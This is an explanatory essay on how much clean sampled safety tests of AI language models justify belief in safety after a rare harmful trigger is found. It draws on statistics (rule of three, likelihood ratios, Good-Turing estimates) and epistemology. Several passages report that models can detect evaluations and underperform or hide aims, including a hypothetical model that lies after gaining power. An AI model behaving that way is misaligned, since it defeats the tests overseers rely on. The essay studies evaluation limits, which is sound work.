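# Believing an AI model is safe on the evidence of sampled tests after a rare harmful input is found

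## The problem, and what "the model is safe" can mean

An AI language model takes a piece of text (a prompt, or query) and produces an answer. Developers test such models before release and conclude from the results that a model is safe enough to use. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major laboratory now publishes such tests, and regulators have begun to treat them as the main evidence for their decisions. No developer can try every prompt that users might send, so the conclusion always covers prompts that nobody tested. Sometimes, after the tests have shown no harm and the model has gone into service, someone discovers an input, possibly a very rare one, that makes it cause harm. The value of the earlier tests as evidence then depends on what the developer took them to show and on what makes a belief justified.

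There are two main ways to test a model. In a *sampled evaluation*, the tester draws a limited number of inputs, has the model answer them, and counts the harmful answers. A count of zero is a *clean result*. In *red-teaming*, people or other programs deliberately search for inputs that make the model cause harm, usually basing each attempt on the result of the last. Kaur uses "red-team evaluation" for both, but counts a hundred independent draws as a hundred trials, and a hundred probes by an expert, each depending on the answer to the one before, as a single trial. To judge how much evidence of safety an unsuccessful search provides, one would also need to know how often the same search succeeds against a model that does have the fault. Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports this.

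The *operating distribution* is how often each kind of input occurs when the model is in real use. The *harm rate* is the probability that an input drawn from that distribution gets a harmful answer. Many published tests use lists of hostile prompts that researchers wrote themselves, which are not samples of real use. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution puts no upper limit on harm under another unless a further assumption links them, because all the harmful answers could come from inputs that are common in real use but rare in the test. The harm rate also depends on the judge, since a stricter reviewer counts more of the same model's answers as harmful.

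### The example

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use, samples one answer to each, and sees no harm. Later someone finds a *trigger*, meaning an input or narrow kind of input on which the model causes harm although it behaves well almost everywhere else. This trigger occurs in one query in a billion and always causes harm. If the service handles 100 million queries a day, the harm happens about once every ten days, or about 36 times a year.

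The example favors the developer in two ways. The test prompts come from the operating distribution itself, and the trigger works every time, so a single answer to it would have exposed the fault. Real faults can be less regular because models choose their words partly at random. Kaur cites a disclosure about Anthropic's Claude 2 model, in which one problem prompt disrupted the model in only about half of the sampled answers. Even with both advantages, the probability that 10,000 draws include an input with a frequency of one in a billion is about one in 100,000. A developer who repeated the whole evaluation every day could expect to wait about 270 years for the trigger to turn up, so missing it does not imply that the testing was careless.

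How much the developer learns from the discovery can vary widely. At best, the developer has the exact trigger, such as a string of characters that a user sent and that produces the harm again when resent. The developer can then search the logs for it and estimate how common it is, but a month of traffic holds only three billion queries, so the estimate would rest on about three occurrences.

Or the developer may know only what kind of input it was. Perhaps the service deletes queries for privacy but keeps a label, which shows that the request was in a rare dialect and about the dose of a veterinary drug. Most requests of that kind may be harmless, and the developer cannot tell which ones are harmful.

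The developer may also know only that some trigger exists. An outside tester might announce having found one but not reveal it, or an investigator might trace an injury to the service but find no record of the exchange. The trigger's frequency is still one in a billion, but nobody at the company knows that figure.

### Four claims

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) states that safety has no single concise definition. Workshop participants offered several, including that "bad things do not happen", that a system has a good record on an empirical measure such as miles driven without accident, and that it withstands a specified kind of attack. They agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs care. For the example, it helps to separate four claims.

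1. The *no-harm claim*: no input makes the model cause harm.
2. The *rate claim*: the harm rate is below a stated limit.
3. The *expected-harm claim*: the harm rate multiplied by the severity of the harm is acceptable.
4. The *search claim*: no one who searches with given resources will find a harmful input.

The trigger refutes the no-harm claim, however rare the input is and whether or not the developer has seen it, because one counterexample is enough to refute a statement about all cases. But the claim was a poor one to make anyway. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, says it is a misunderstanding to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, because every product carries some risk. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and advises writers to replace the word with the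 objective where they can, as in "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". A developer following this advice would publish a harm rate instead of calling the model safe.

The guide describes "safe" as protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". On that wording, a model could stop being safe once someone recognised the trigger, even though the model itself had not changed. The formal definition avoids this problem because it is based on tolerable risk.

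Whether the trigger refutes a claim about the harm rate depends on the limit claimed. If the developer claimed a rate below one in a thousand, the trigger uses up only a millionth of that allowance, and the claim is as well supported as before. If the developer claimed a rate below one in a billion, the trigger refutes it. The clean test result supports, at the usual 95 percent confidence, a rate below about three in 10,000, which at this volume would still allow 30,000 harmful answers a day. Between that rate and one in a billion is a range of more than five orders of magnitude, where the tests never supported the claim and the trigger does not refute it. A developer who claimed "fewer than one in ten million" from this sample would have lacked support even if no trigger had been found. One trigger might also be a sign of more, which would weaken a rate claim indirectly, but that takes a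 further argument.

The expected-harm claim depends on severity as well as probability. *AI and World Models* (2026), a proposal for building safer AI systems, defines "safe" as meaning that the probability of harm times a measure of its severity falls below some certified acceptable level. A clean test result contains no harm, so it gives no information about severity, and the trigger may be the developer's first evidence of how bad a failure can be. If each occurrence costs someone $10,000, the expected cost is $1,000 a day, or a thousandth of a cent per query, which many people would accept. If each occurrence kills one person, the same trigger causes about 36 deaths a year. If each occurrence costs $10 billion, the expected cost is $10 per query. The harm rate is the same in all three cases, but the trigger refutes the expected-harm claim in the last case and not in the first. The acceptable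 level is a social judgment, as in the ISO/IEC guide, which defines tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context based on the current values of society.

The search claim differs in kind from the previous two because a searcher does not draw inputs from the operating distribution. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a textbook chapter, objects to defining security risk by probability and severity, arguing that probability does not belong in the definition. In the example, the trigger has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in ordinary use, but someone who has the string and wants to cause the harm will type it in. For the same reason, 10,000 prompts from ordinary users are weak evidence about what a determined searcher would find.

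Whether the trigger refutes the search claim depends on the resources used to find it. If the developer claimed that hobbyists would find nothing, the claim is false when a hobbyist found the trigger in a weekend. It may still be true when a well-funded laboratory spent a year on the search, at least until the laboratory publishes its findings. The claim has to specify the searcher's resources, because a searcher with unlimited resources would find every harmful input, making the search claim equivalent to the no-harm claim.

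What the developer knows about the trigger matters for all of these except the no-harm claim.

| Claim | Exact trigger known | Only its kind known | Only its existence known |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-harm | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Rate | Refuted for limits of one in a billion or lower; otherwise the trigger alone changes little | Weakened by an uncertain amount, at most the frequency of the whole kind | No figure to add; only very strict limits come into doubt |
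| Expected-harm | The developer can work out this trigger's share | Severity perhaps known, frequency only within a range | Frequency unknown; severity known only if someone reported the harm |
| Search | Refuted if the finder kept within the stated resources | The same, and later searchers know where to look | Weakened; refuted only if the finder's effort is known and was within the stated resources |

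### Whether safety belongs to the model at all

All four claims are about "the model", and a well-known objection is that this is a mistake. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in March 2024 in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to get people to open a harmful link. A phishing email can read exactly like an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about safety without specifying where and how people use the model. One exception they give is sexual abuse material involving children, which is wrong however people use it.

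Engineers who study accidents hold a more general form of the view. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to separate two properties that discussions of AI often confuse. *Reliability* is how consistently a component does what its specification requires, and a tester can measure it on the model alone. *Safety* is a property of the whole system, which includes the model, surrounding software, users, procedures and organisations. Neither guarantees the other. A face-recognition system can be highly accurate and still do harm when malicious people use it. Aviation can be safe even though weather models make wrong predictions, because pilots get fresh measurements and are trained for sudden changes. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, uses a related distinction to criticise the safety policies of the large AI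 companies. In Singhal's view, these policies mostly provide security, which means they enforce a boundary the developer drew around one component, and this does not establish that the risk across the whole system is tolerable. For example, a locked cabinet secures the gun inside it, but a society's safety from guns depends on its laws, training and norms.

The objection weakens the example. Reviewers who read 10,000 answers and found nothing wrong measured something close to reliability. They could have passed a polite email that a fraudster later used, in which case the true number of harms was not zero. A wrong answer can also cause no harm. If the trigger yields a wrong dose for an animal, a filter may block the answer or a vet may notice the mistake. The claim that the trigger "always causes harm" therefore assumes a deployment in which someone acts on the answer and nothing stops them.

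Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not rule out asking whether a model is safe. They write mainly about misuse, and they acknowledge that their argument applies less strongly to other failures, including accidents and adversarial inputs, where most triggers belong. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protective measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), by safety engineers at the University of York, names the two levels. "Downstream" safety concerns a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on given roads in given weather, while "upstream" safety concerns what a general model could do in any application, such as explain how to make a bomb.

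The best response is to accept the correction and restate the claims, replacing "the model" with "the model in this service, with these users and these filters". Each claim keeps its meaning. The trigger then counts as a failure of that system if it gets past the filters, and the same questions about the tests still apply. Kaur similarly treats a measured harm rate as a property of the model, the way of eliciting answers, the scoring rule, the kind of threat and the sampling method together. The 10,000 prompts are therefore evidence about one deployment. If the developer sells the same model to a hospital, the prompts are not a sample of the hospital's use.

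### Justified belief and two ways to lose it

Whether these claims are true is a separate question from whether the developer may believe them. A *justified belief* is one that its holder is entitled to on the grounds available. *Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it roughly as a belief strongly connected to the truth by evidence, reasons, or a way of forming beliefs that indicates that they are true. Philosophers have long disputed which of these connections count. On most views, though, a person can be justified in believing something false, and can lose that justification by learning something new.

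The new information is then a *defeater*. McGrath's *Undercutting Defeat* separates defeat from forgetting. In defeat, the person still has the old ground, but it no longer justifies the belief. Defeat can also be partial and only reduce the support. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, and the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the grounds do not support the belief, and it leaves open whether the belief is true. For example, a visitor to a factory sees objects that look red on an assembly line, then learns that red lamps are shining on them. The objects may still be red, but their appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

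Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* gives a case closer to sampling. A pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texans how they will vote, 87 percent answer Republican, and the pollster concludes that roughly 87 percent of Texans will vote that way. Then the pollster learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. This discovery makes the poll worthless, but it is not evidence that the true figure is something else.

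The closest parallel to the coin flip in AI testing is a model that behaves differently when someone is testing it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for a report by international experts, states that some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. A developer who learned this about the model in the example would have an undercutting defeater for the clean result, even without a trigger.

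The trigger seems at first only to rebut the no-harm claim. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives a nearly identical example. Someone sees many swans, all white, and infers that all swans are white, but then a black swan appears in Australia. The observer must give up the generalisation but has no reason to doubt that the earlier swans were white. Likewise, the developer must give up the no-harm claim, but the 10,000 harmless answers were still harmless. They can still support a weaker conclusion, such as an upper limit on the harm rate, unless the trigger also reveals a flaw in how the developer drew that conclusion from the sample.

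Engineers have borrowed this vocabulary for *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Under the method that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopts, the main claim lacks support until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The team also needs a way to incorporate vulnerabilities discovered after deployment. Finding a trigger therefore reopens the case, but the team must still decide whether to withdraw, restate or keep the main claim.

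### Two arguments

Two lines of reasoning start from the discovery, and it is easy to slide from one into the other. The *argument from the trigger* is about the model:

1. A model is safe only if no input makes it cause harm.
2. The trigger makes this model cause harm.
3. Therefore this model is not safe.

The argument is valid and its second premise is an observation, so the dispute is about the first premise, which defines safety as the no-harm claim. Anyone who follows ISO/IEC will reject that premise. A defender might answer that some harms are so grave that even a single trigger is unacceptable, and almost anyone would agree for harms on the scale of a mass poisoning every ten days. But that answer relies on severity, so it replaces the first premise with the expected-harm claim, and the argument then works for grave harms but fails for trivial ones. Even when the argument works, its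 conclusion is only about the model, and the developer could still have been justified in believing the model safe the day before.

The *argument from the missed failure* is about the tests:

1. The tests gave a clean result although the model had a trigger.
2. They would also have given a clean result if the model had other failures of this sort.
3. Evidence that would have been the same whether or not a claim is true cannot justify believing the claim.
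4. Therefore the clean result cannot justify believing that the model is free of other failures.

The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a related but more sweeping argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, which relies on merely possible triggers. Suppose one model has learned to tell people the truth, and another has learned to tell the truth until it gains power on a certain date and to lie from then on. Both behave identically in every test before that date. Tests cover a tiny subset of the conditions a model could meet, so in Arvan's view they can give at best an illusion of safety. If the small size of the subset were enough to show this, it would also rule out inferences we accept. Biologists examined a small share of all mammals and concluded that mammals are warm-blooded, which is Pollock's stock example of an inference that could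 have gone wrong and still justified its conclusion. Arvan's further point, that models can recognise tests and hide their aims, is more serious because it would give a specific reason to distrust a particular sample.

The version that starts from a real trigger is harder to dismiss, and whether its second premise is true depends on what "of this sort" covers. The premise is practically true of any single failure as rare as the trigger, since the sample had one chance in 100,000 of catching it. It is false of a failure that affects one query in a thousand, because a sample of 10,000 random prompts would miss that only about once in 22,000 attempts. It is also false of many very rare failures taken together. If the model had a million separate triggers, each with a frequency of one in a billion, together they would affect one query in a thousand, and the sample would almost certainly have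 hit one of them. So the tests provide evidence about rare failures as a group, although they had almost no chance of catching any particular one.

The third premise is about justified belief in general, and philosophers disagree about it. Someone who thinks high probability is enough to justify belief can deny the premise, because a claim may be very probable on evidence that would have looked the same if the claim were false. But philosophers who think a good method must be able to show when a claim is false will want to keep some form of the premise.

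The argument also raises a puzzle about timing. It holds that the discovery is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it shows clean results of this kind to be poor grounds for believing the model is safe. But anyone could have worked out beforehand that 10,000 draws would almost certainly miss an input with a frequency of one in a billion. If that makes the developer's grounds poor, they were already poor before anyone found the trigger. The discovery adds the information that this model does contain at least one such failure, which was previously only a possibility. It is still open whether that is enough to take away a justification the developer had the day before.

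## What a run of tests without failures supports

The developer in the example could have calculated before testing how much evidence of safety a run without failures would provide. The calculation is short, and medical researchers have long used it to interpret trials in which no patient was harmed.

### The upper limit on the harm rate

Call the model's harm rate p. One randomly drawn prompt then gets a harmless answer with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances of another, the probability that all n of them get harmless answers is (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, look for the value of p at which a clean result becomes too improbable to take seriously. At 95 percent confidence, the cutoff is a probability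 of 5 percent, so they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model produces no harmful outputs on 10,000 sampled prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its harm rate is 0.0002995, or just under 3 in 10,000. A model with exactly that harm rate would pass the test one time in twenty, and a worse model would pass less often.

The shortcut is to divide 3 by n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the equation reduces to np = 3. Doctors know this as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, for samples of more than 30.

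This limit is why the clean result does not rule out 30,000 harmful answers a day. At 99 percent confidence, the limit rises to 4.6 in 10,000, or 46,000 harmful answers a day. Halving the limit takes twice as many prompts. To lower it to one in a billion, the frequency of the trigger, the developer would need three billion answers without a harmful one, which is a month of the service's entire traffic.

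The clean result sets no lower limit above zero on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a weakness of the standard method for language models, because when harm is rare, it takes an enormous number of samples to show that the rate is not zero. The 10,000 harmless answers are compatible with both a model that never fails and one that fails 30,000 times a day.

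### Why 95 percent confidence is not a 95 percent probability

The 95 percent figure describes the method. Whatever a model's true harm rate, a tester who applies the method repeatedly will get a limit above that rate at least 95 percent of the time. This does not establish how often the limit is right among tests without failures, so it does not justify concluding that the harm rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 3 in 10,000.

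Suppose a company tests 100,000 models with 10,000 prompts each, and every model has a harm rate of 5 in 10,000. About 670 models will produce no failures by luck. If the company announces that each of these has a harm rate of at most 3 in 10,000, it will be wrong about all of them. The same announcement would be correct if all the models were nearly perfect. The probability that the limit holds after a clean result therefore depends on how common low harm rates were among the models to begin with, which the test does not show.

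Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, trace the point back to Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who devised the method in the 1930s. Neyman asked whether the true value has the stated probability of lying within limits already calculated from a sample, and replied that the answer is "obviously in the negative". In his view, people who use the method decide to act as if the true value lies within the limits, and this decision involves no belief about the value. A developer who wants to know what to believe about a model's safety therefore needs more than a confidence interval.

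The misreading is common even among trained people. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students and professionals interpret such results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2 percent recognised all six as false. More experienced respondents did hardly any better.

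*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that calculating how probable a given harm rate is requires a *prior distribution*, which states how likely each possible rate was before the test. The test result then updates those probabilities. The choice of prior matters a great deal when the test finds no harms. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) compared several priors that statisticians use to represent knowing nothing, and got very different answers from the same data.

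One popular prior treats every harm rate from zero to 100 percent as equally likely. After 10,000 harmless answers, it gives a 63 percent probability that the rate is below one in 10,000. The Jeffreys prior, also popular, puts more weight on rates near zero and near 100 percent, and gives 84 percent. The probability that the rate is below one in a billion is one in 100,000 under the first prior and about one in 280 under the Jeffreys prior. The 10,000 answers provide little information about rates that low, so the result depends almost entirely on the prior. Winkler and colleagues add that neither prior is believable, since before any testing both give even odds that the rate is above 50 percent. They recommend a prior based on what people actually know, such as the record of similar products.

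They also warn against using the upper limit as an estimate. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out how likely she was to have the disease, they needed the test's false alarm rate. The rule of three puts this rate at no more than 3 in 13,000, which gives a 1.8 percent chance of disease. Their best estimate of the rate was lower, 1 in 14,000, which gives a 5.3 percent chance. The seemingly cautious figure understated the danger to the child by almost two thirds. Likewise, the 30,000 harmful answers a day in the example is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence, not a forecast.

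### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur measures the strength of the evidence with a *likelihood ratio*, which does not need a prior. This is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying someone's earlier odds on the first hypothesis by this ratio gives the odds they should accept after the test. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

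Kaur compares a model with harm rate p to a better model with half that rate, because halving is the improvement that safety reports claim most often. If n tests produce no failures, the likelihood ratio of the worse model to the better one is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests that researchers often use to test models. If p is one in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds between the two models should then give the worse one a probability of 44 percent. That is a small change from 50 percent, even though a safety report might present the same result as a perfect score.

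Kaur also calculates how often a bad model would pass. A model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 gets through 520 prompts without a harmful answer 59.4 percent of the time. This is the probability that a bad model passes, not the probability that a model which passed is bad. Because a perfect model always passes, the same figure is also the likelihood ratio between the bad model and a perfect one. The strength of a clean result as evidence therefore depends on the alternative, and it is weaker when the alternative is a model that fails half as often.

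Solving the formula for sample size gives the number of tests a claim requires. Kaur gives the following figures for a clean result and for a model with half the harm rate.

| What the clean result would establish | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift toward the better model by a factor of 2 | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
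| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A sample of any size gives an upper limit on the harm rate, though a small sample gives a high one. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to support every claim in the table at a rate of one in 100, but only the weakest at one in 1,000. The 10,000 prompts in the example are enough for every claim at one in 1,000 and for none at one in 10,000. How large a shift a developer should require depends on how serious a mistake would be.

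Since rarer harms require larger samples, random testing on any fixed budget is of little use below a certain harm rate. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials and requires the results to shift the odds by at least a factor of two. This puts the boundary at about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than this, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for larger benchmarks and to rely on other kinds of evidence.

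The boundary depends on its assumptions. A stricter judge raises the measured rate of harm, which can bring a type of harm back within the range that tests can detect. The boundary also depends on the budget of 100,000, and a developer using automated judges could review far more. The service in the example handles that many queries in under a minute and a half. But even a twofold shift at the trigger's rate of one in a billion would require the judges to find no harm in 1.4 billion answers, or two weeks of all traffic. If they raised a false alarm once in a million answers, someone would have to check 1,400 false alarms.

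### When a clean result outweighs an observed harm

A run of tests without failures can be stronger evidence than one observed failure, though people often assume otherwise. Kaur finds that the comparison depends on how common the harm is. With 520 prompts, a clean result is the stronger evidence if the worse model's harm rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000, and one harmful answer is stronger below that.

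If the worse model gives harmful answers at a rate of one in 100, it should produce about five in 520 answers, and the better model between two and three. Seeing none would be surprising for either model, but much more so for the worse one, so it shifts the odds toward the better model by a factor of almost 14. Seeing exactly one is also fewer than expected from either model, and it shifts the odds toward the better one by a factor of about 7. Kaur compares the sizes of these two shifts, which here are in the same direction.

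A clean result and a single harm favor different models only when the worse model's rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000. At 2 in 1,000, for instance, a clean result favors the better model by a factor of 1.7, while one harm favors the worse model by a factor of 1.2. So a clean result outweighs a harm that counts against the model only when the worse model's rate is in the narrow range from 1.3 to 2.7 in 1,000.

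For rarer harms, a harmful answer is instead stronger evidence than a clean result. At a rate of one in 100,000, both models would almost always pass, so a clean result shifts the odds by less than half a percent. One harmful answer nearly doubles the odds that the tested model is the worse one. It cannot more than double them because the worse model is assumed to be only twice as likely to fail on any prompt.

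All this concerns how often a model causes harm. Kaur's analysis treats the evidence differently when the question is whether the model can produce a certain harmful output at all, however it is prompted. A single failure that testers can reproduce is then close to conclusive, allowing only for the chance of a false positive. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, no matter how many prompts it covers. The no-harm claim is about what the model can produce, so 10,000 harmless answers did very little to support it.

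### When 10,000 answers are worth fewer

The formula (1 − p)^n holds only for independent draws from the operating distribution, and the prompts in many test sets are not independent. Test writers often start from a modest number of templates and write many variants of each. A model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well, so later variants add less information than fresh prompts would.

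Suppose the developer had drawn only 400 prompts from real use and had a program write 24 variants of each, making 400 families of 25. Statisticians correct for the correlation between outcomes in the same family with the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have with a simple random sample. For families of equal size m, it is approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation within families, meaning the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between families.

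If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Dividing 10,000 by 3.4 gives an *effective sample size* of about 2,900, and the rule of three gives a limit of about one in 1,000, or 100,000 harmful answers a day instead of 30,000. If ρ is 1, all the variants in a family succeed or fail together, so the design effect is 25. The effective sample size is then 400, the number of original prompts, and the limit rises to 750,000 harmful answers a day.

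These adjusted limits are rough. Kaur recommends using the effective sample size only as a guide and calculating the final limit from a model that lets the harm rate differ between families, such as the beta-binomial. With ρ at 0.1, the beta-binomial gives a limit of about 6 in 10,000, which is lower than the limit from the effective sample size but still twice the original limit.

Researchers have often found that correlated answers require a large correction to the sample size. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, the correlation among 20 answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with many questions about each passage and found that the usual formula gave a third of the true uncertainty, so the questions were equivalent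 to about a ninth as many independent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that treating paraphrases and repeated answers as independent would have inflated one of its sample sizes more than a hundredfold.

The correction is harder to make when a test finds no harmful answers, because ρ measures variation in outcomes and such a test has none. The developer has to take ρ from another test or assume a value. It is better to avoid the problem by drawing prompts independently, as the developer in the example did with 10,000 separate prompts from live traffic. Those draws are independent even if many users send the same text. Picking 400 users and taking 25 prompts from each would have made them dependent.

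The developer also sampled only one answer to each prompt, which is a sound way to estimate the harm rate. Miller shows that sampling more answers to the same prompt reduces only the uncertainty from the model's randomness, not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Counting those answers as new trials would repeat the mistake made with the 25 variants.

But the resulting limit applies to the rate of harmful answers, and it can badly understate how many prompts can cause harm. Suppose one prompt in 100 is risky, and each risky prompt gets a harmful answer one time in 100. A sample of 10,000 prompts would include about 100 risky ones, and the developer would still have a 37 percent chance of seeing no harm. The overall harm rate would be only one in 10,000, which is within the limit, but at 100 million prompts a day, a million would be risky. A user who sent one of them 100 times would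 have a 63 percent chance of getting a harmful answer.

A model can refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models and sampled 20 answers to each request under different randomness settings. Depending on the model, the verdict changed between refusing, partly complying and complying for 18 to 28 percent of the requests. In the one model for which Larsen measured this, a single answer matched the majority verdict 92.5 percent of the time. Some of the variation came from the AI judge, which occasionally gave different verdicts on identical answers. Much of it came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable what counts as harm. Verdicts on requests about self-harm were almost perfectly stable. Larsen did not test large models, so the percentages may not carry over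 to them.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) proposes running each prompt many times and estimating a separate failure probability for each prompt. This would expose a model that usually refuses a request but sometimes complies, which a single run would probably miss. With a fixed number of runs, though, testers can cover fewer prompts.

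Test reports do not always make clear whether a rate refers to prompts or to answers. The Claude 2 report that Kaur discusses lists 4 problem prompts out of 328, with five answers sampled per prompt. This supports an estimate that between 0.33 and 3.09 percent of prompts are problem prompts. Users receive answers, however, and readers cannot calculate the rate of harmful answers because the report does not give their number among the 1,640 sampled.

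### The trigger does not contradict the limit

The trigger in the example always causes harm, so neither problem affects the calculation. The sample had a one in 100,000 chance of containing the trigger, so a model with no other fault would pass the tests with probability 0.99999, compared with 1 for a model with no fault at all. This likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that the clean result gave almost no evidence that the model lacked triggers this rare.

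The limit on the harm rate still holds after the discovery, because it would take about 300,000 triggers this rare to reach it. This partly resolves the puzzle about timing. A developer who inferred from the test that no such trigger existed was already mistaken on the day of the test, but this trigger's frequency alone is no reason to withdraw the conclusion that the harm rate was low.

The clean result can still be useful after the discovery. If the developer knows only that some trigger exists, the test limits how common it can be, provided the trigger works every time. Drug regulators use a similar method. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect first appears after a drug is on sale, official guidance is to assign it a frequency of 3 divided by the number of patients in the earlier trials. This figure can be far too high,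 and in the example it would overstate the trigger's frequency by a factor of 300,000.

### A more pessimistic view

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show that a model has an ability but can never show that it lacks one, because someone may later find a better way of using the model. In one test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on only 5 percent of flaws of one type. Another team then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it succeeded on 71 percent at the first attempt and on all of them when allowed several attempts.

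Kaur's calculation supports this view about what a model can do under any method of prompting, because a clean result then has a likelihood ratio of about 1. It also supports the view for harms below the boundary, where no random sample of practical size is informative. It does not support the view about how often a model causes harm in ordinary use. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that performance on a random sample of tasks predicts performance on other tasks from the same set, and the upper limit on the harm rate assumes only this.

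Their more serious worry is that a model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Kaur accepts that a run without failures would then be weaker evidence of safety than the formula indicates. Drawing more prompts would not solve the problem, because a model that recognised the test could make all 10,000 answers harmless, and they would no longer be independent trials.

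## How much of a model's use a sample covers

The limit of 3 in 10,000 depends only on the number of prompts, not on what they were about. A developer who reads them also learns how varied the service's use is. If users keep asking for the same few hundred things, 10,000 prompts probably include nearly all of them. But if almost every prompt is about something new, the sample must miss much of the use.

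Suppose the developer sorts prompts into kinds, for instance by topic, language and task. *Coverage* is the share of the operating distribution that belongs to kinds seen in the sample. The *missing mass* is one minus coverage, or the probability that the next query is of a kind not in the sample. Both weight each kind by how often people use it, so a sample can miss thousands of kinds and still have high coverage. The missing mass also differs from sample to sample (*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, 2025). A second sample of 10,000 prompts from the same service would miss different kinds.

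### Estimating the untested share

The developer cannot observe the kinds of query missing from the sample, but can estimate their total share of use from *singletons*, the kinds that appear in the sample exactly once. The developer could set aside one of the 10,000 prompts and check whether the other 9,999 include its kind. Because the prompts are independent draws, this is equivalent to checking a new query against a sample of 9,999. Repeated for every prompt, the check finds no match only for singletons. If there are 400 singletons, it finds no match 4 percent of the time, so about 4 percent of use, or four million queries a day, belongs to kinds that nobody tested.

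The algebra gives the same answer. A kind that makes up a share p of use is absent from n draws with probability (1 − p)^n, and appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing over all kinds gives:

expected missing mass after n draws = Σ p(1 − p)^n

expected number of singletons ÷ n = Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

The second line is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. Dividing the number of singletons by the sample size therefore overstates the missing mass on average, but by at most 1/n, or a hundredth of a percentage point here. The quotient is called the *Good-Turing estimate*, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) traces it to the codebreaking that Good and Alan Turing did during the Second World War.

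A single sample can still be unlucky. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for every possible distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N draws is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true missing mass. For 10,000 prompts and 95 percent confidence, this comes to 5.1 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 9 percent.

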